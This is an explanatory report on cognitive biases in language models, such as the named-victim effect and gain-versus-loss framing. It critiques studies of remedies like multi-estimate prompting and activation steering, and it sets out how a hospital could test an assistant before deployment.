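People sometimes judge options differently when they see them together, because they can compare them. Raiyan tested whether showing options together reduces models' preference for a named victim. Some prompts described only the named child, some gave only statistics about the food crisis, and some included both.

In separate prompts, the models gave an average of $2.94 to the child and $2.78 in response to the statistics, a d of 0.14. With both appeals in the prompt, the average was $2.85. Raiyan reports that side-by-side evaluation halved the effect, to a d of 0.07. But the 0.07 compares the child-only prompt with the combined prompt rather than with the statistics-only prompt. Because the combined average lies between the other two, it is necessarily closer to the child-only average than the statistics-only average is, so the smaller difference doesn't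 show that the preference weakened.

The paper is also unclear about what the $2.85 measures. Its methods section describes the figure for the combined prompt as the amount for the named child, yet when the models divided a shared $5, the child received only $2.47 and the relief fund $1.28. That gap was $1.19, compared with 16 cents between the separate prompts. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because in the shared task giving more to one recipient leaves less for the other. Still, the models clearly favoured the child even when the prompt included both appeals.

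Side-by-side comparison can still help expose a preference, since a reviewer can see that the model gave the child nearly twice as much as the fund. But it can introduce an order effect, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of cases. Comparing every pair among 100 grant applications would take 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if each pair appeared in both orders.

### Asking for several estimates

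In some experiments, averaging several estimates from the same person has been more accurate than using a single one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether something similar works for models. Under a typical prompt, the model gives five estimates of a probability and assigns each a weight for how likely it is to be right. Software then calculates the weighted average.

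One of Jhang's experiments tested four ways of asking on Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6. Some problems required Bayes' rule. Others tested framing with a calculation that has a right answer. Suppose treatment succeeds half the time in a group containing 60% of patients, and 40% of the time in the other 40% of patients. The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40%, or 46%. The loss version of the problem gives the failure rates, 50% and 60%, but still asks for the chance of success.

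| Measure, in percentage points | One estimate | Arithmetic written out | Several estimates | Several estimates with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on Bayesian problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on framing problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between gain and loss wording | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates nearly removed the framing gap but made the Bayesian answers worse. Asking for weights as well increased all three errors. The request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves, because averaging the same estimates with equal weights changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

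Even the benefit for framing varied by model. Weighted estimates had an average error 5.76 points lower than single estimates on framing problems, but that average includes a 31.5-point drop for Gemma. The average error of the other three models rose by 2.82 points.

Writing out the arithmetic worked best on all three measures, and here it improved the answers as well as making them consistent. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning helps most when a model can calculate the answer, so reasoning would probably help less with the startup question.

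Jhang also tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on other biases. The effect of asking for several weighted estimates again depended on the model. In one task, Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for several estimates this way increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points.

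In another task, the prompt included advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. This advice should affect the answer, but it influenced gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash less when they gave several estimates. Asking for several estimates isn't a clear improvement, because it can weaken the influence of useful advice as well as that of irrelevant labels. It also makes every answer longer.

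### Adjusting the model's internal activity

A more technical approach changes the numbers a model computes as it processes text, rather than the prompt. Each layer of the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In CogBias, Huang and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies biased reasoning. They reused the guidance for and against mental shortcuts from their classifier test and averaged the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for each kind of guidance. Subtracting one average from the other gave them a direction, written v.

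While the model answers a new question, software subtracts a multiple of this direction from the activation h:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. Huang and colleagues report that bias scores fell by 26% to 32% with the best settings for each family of biases.

Their own checks cast doubt on the explanation, because disturbing the model in almost any way seems to have lowered the bias score. They repeated the procedure with 100 random directions, which should have had no special connection to bias. For judgement biases, the learned direction lowered Llama's score by 0.121, and the random ones lowered it by 0.111 on average. For Qwen, the figures were 0.120 and 0.123. None of the eight differences between learned and random directions was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three of the eight comparisons.

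A model can also show less bias because it no longer works properly. In a preliminary test, accuracy on question answering fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5, and to zero at 1.0. The bias scores of both models fell to zero at strengths between 3 and 8, but a model that can't answer simple questions can't give useful advice.

The paper reports that Llama kept its abilities, losing less than one point on average across 25 benchmarks. But that result is for a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. The larger reductions in Llama's bias required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. For Qwen, a strength of 2.2 reduced judgement biases by 13.5% but also lowered benchmark scores by 19 points on average. Under the stronger settings, Qwen's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by as much as 50.5 points.

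The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, so most users of closed models such as GPT and Claude can't apply it. Developers would need to find new directions for each model, because the directions learned from Llama didn't match Qwen's. This evidence doesn't support using the method in a hospital or bank.

### Testing a system before using it

A deployer can find out whether a remedy works by testing the whole system, including the prompt, the software around the model and the answer format that staff or customers will see. For example, a hospital whose assistant advises patients about treatments could proceed as follows:

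1. Collect a few hundred realistic cases and write each with gain and loss wording. A clinician should check that both versions contain the same facts. Some cases should have poor odds, because loss wording raised Zhang and colleagues' risk ratings most when success was unlikely.
2. Send every version three times, each time in a new conversation. This gives nine comparisons between the two wordings of a case and six between repeated answers to the same wording.
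3. Add a positive control by changing a fact that should alter the advice, such as a new test result that makes the treatment dangerous.
4. Repeat all of this with the remedy, on cases that the developers did not use to design it.
5. Ask clinicians to judge a sample of the answers without telling them which wording or remedy produced each one.

The effect of the frame is how often answers differ between wordings, minus how often they differ by chance when the same wording is repeated. In Zhang and colleagues' conversational test without a remedy, this effect was about 27 percentage points.

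The hospital might get results like these invented ones:

| System | Disagreement between wordings | Disagreement on the same wording | Advice changes when the new fact requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30% | 7% | 92% |
| Rewritten odds | 7% | 7% | 91% |
| Warning to ignore the wording | 8% | 7% | 55% |

The warning makes the advice almost as consistent as rewriting does, but the assistant now misses nearly half of the changes that matter.

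When there is no agreed right answer, a tester can compare the effects of relevant and irrelevant information. In some prompts, Jhang labelled one of two options as the status quo and stated that the label was random, so it should make no difference. In others, an informed adviser recommended one of the options. To check that the test could detect a real influence, Jhang required this advice to change the estimate by at least 5 percentage points.

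If the hospital rewrites the odds into a standard sentence, it should also check the rewritten figures against the original messages, especially those that mention failure or use words instead of numbers. Comparing the two wordings isn't enough, because a rewriter that works correctly makes them identical. The hospital should then reverse the order of the two probabilities in the standard sentence. If the advice changes more often than in the noise baseline, the standard sentence has its own framing effect.

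The hospital also needs to test enough cases. If the model's answer changes in 7% of 400 independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Running the same 20 cases many times would not estimate the rate for new patients that precisely. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, prompt or answer format, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in Zhang and colleagues' ranking when the prompts became more conversational.
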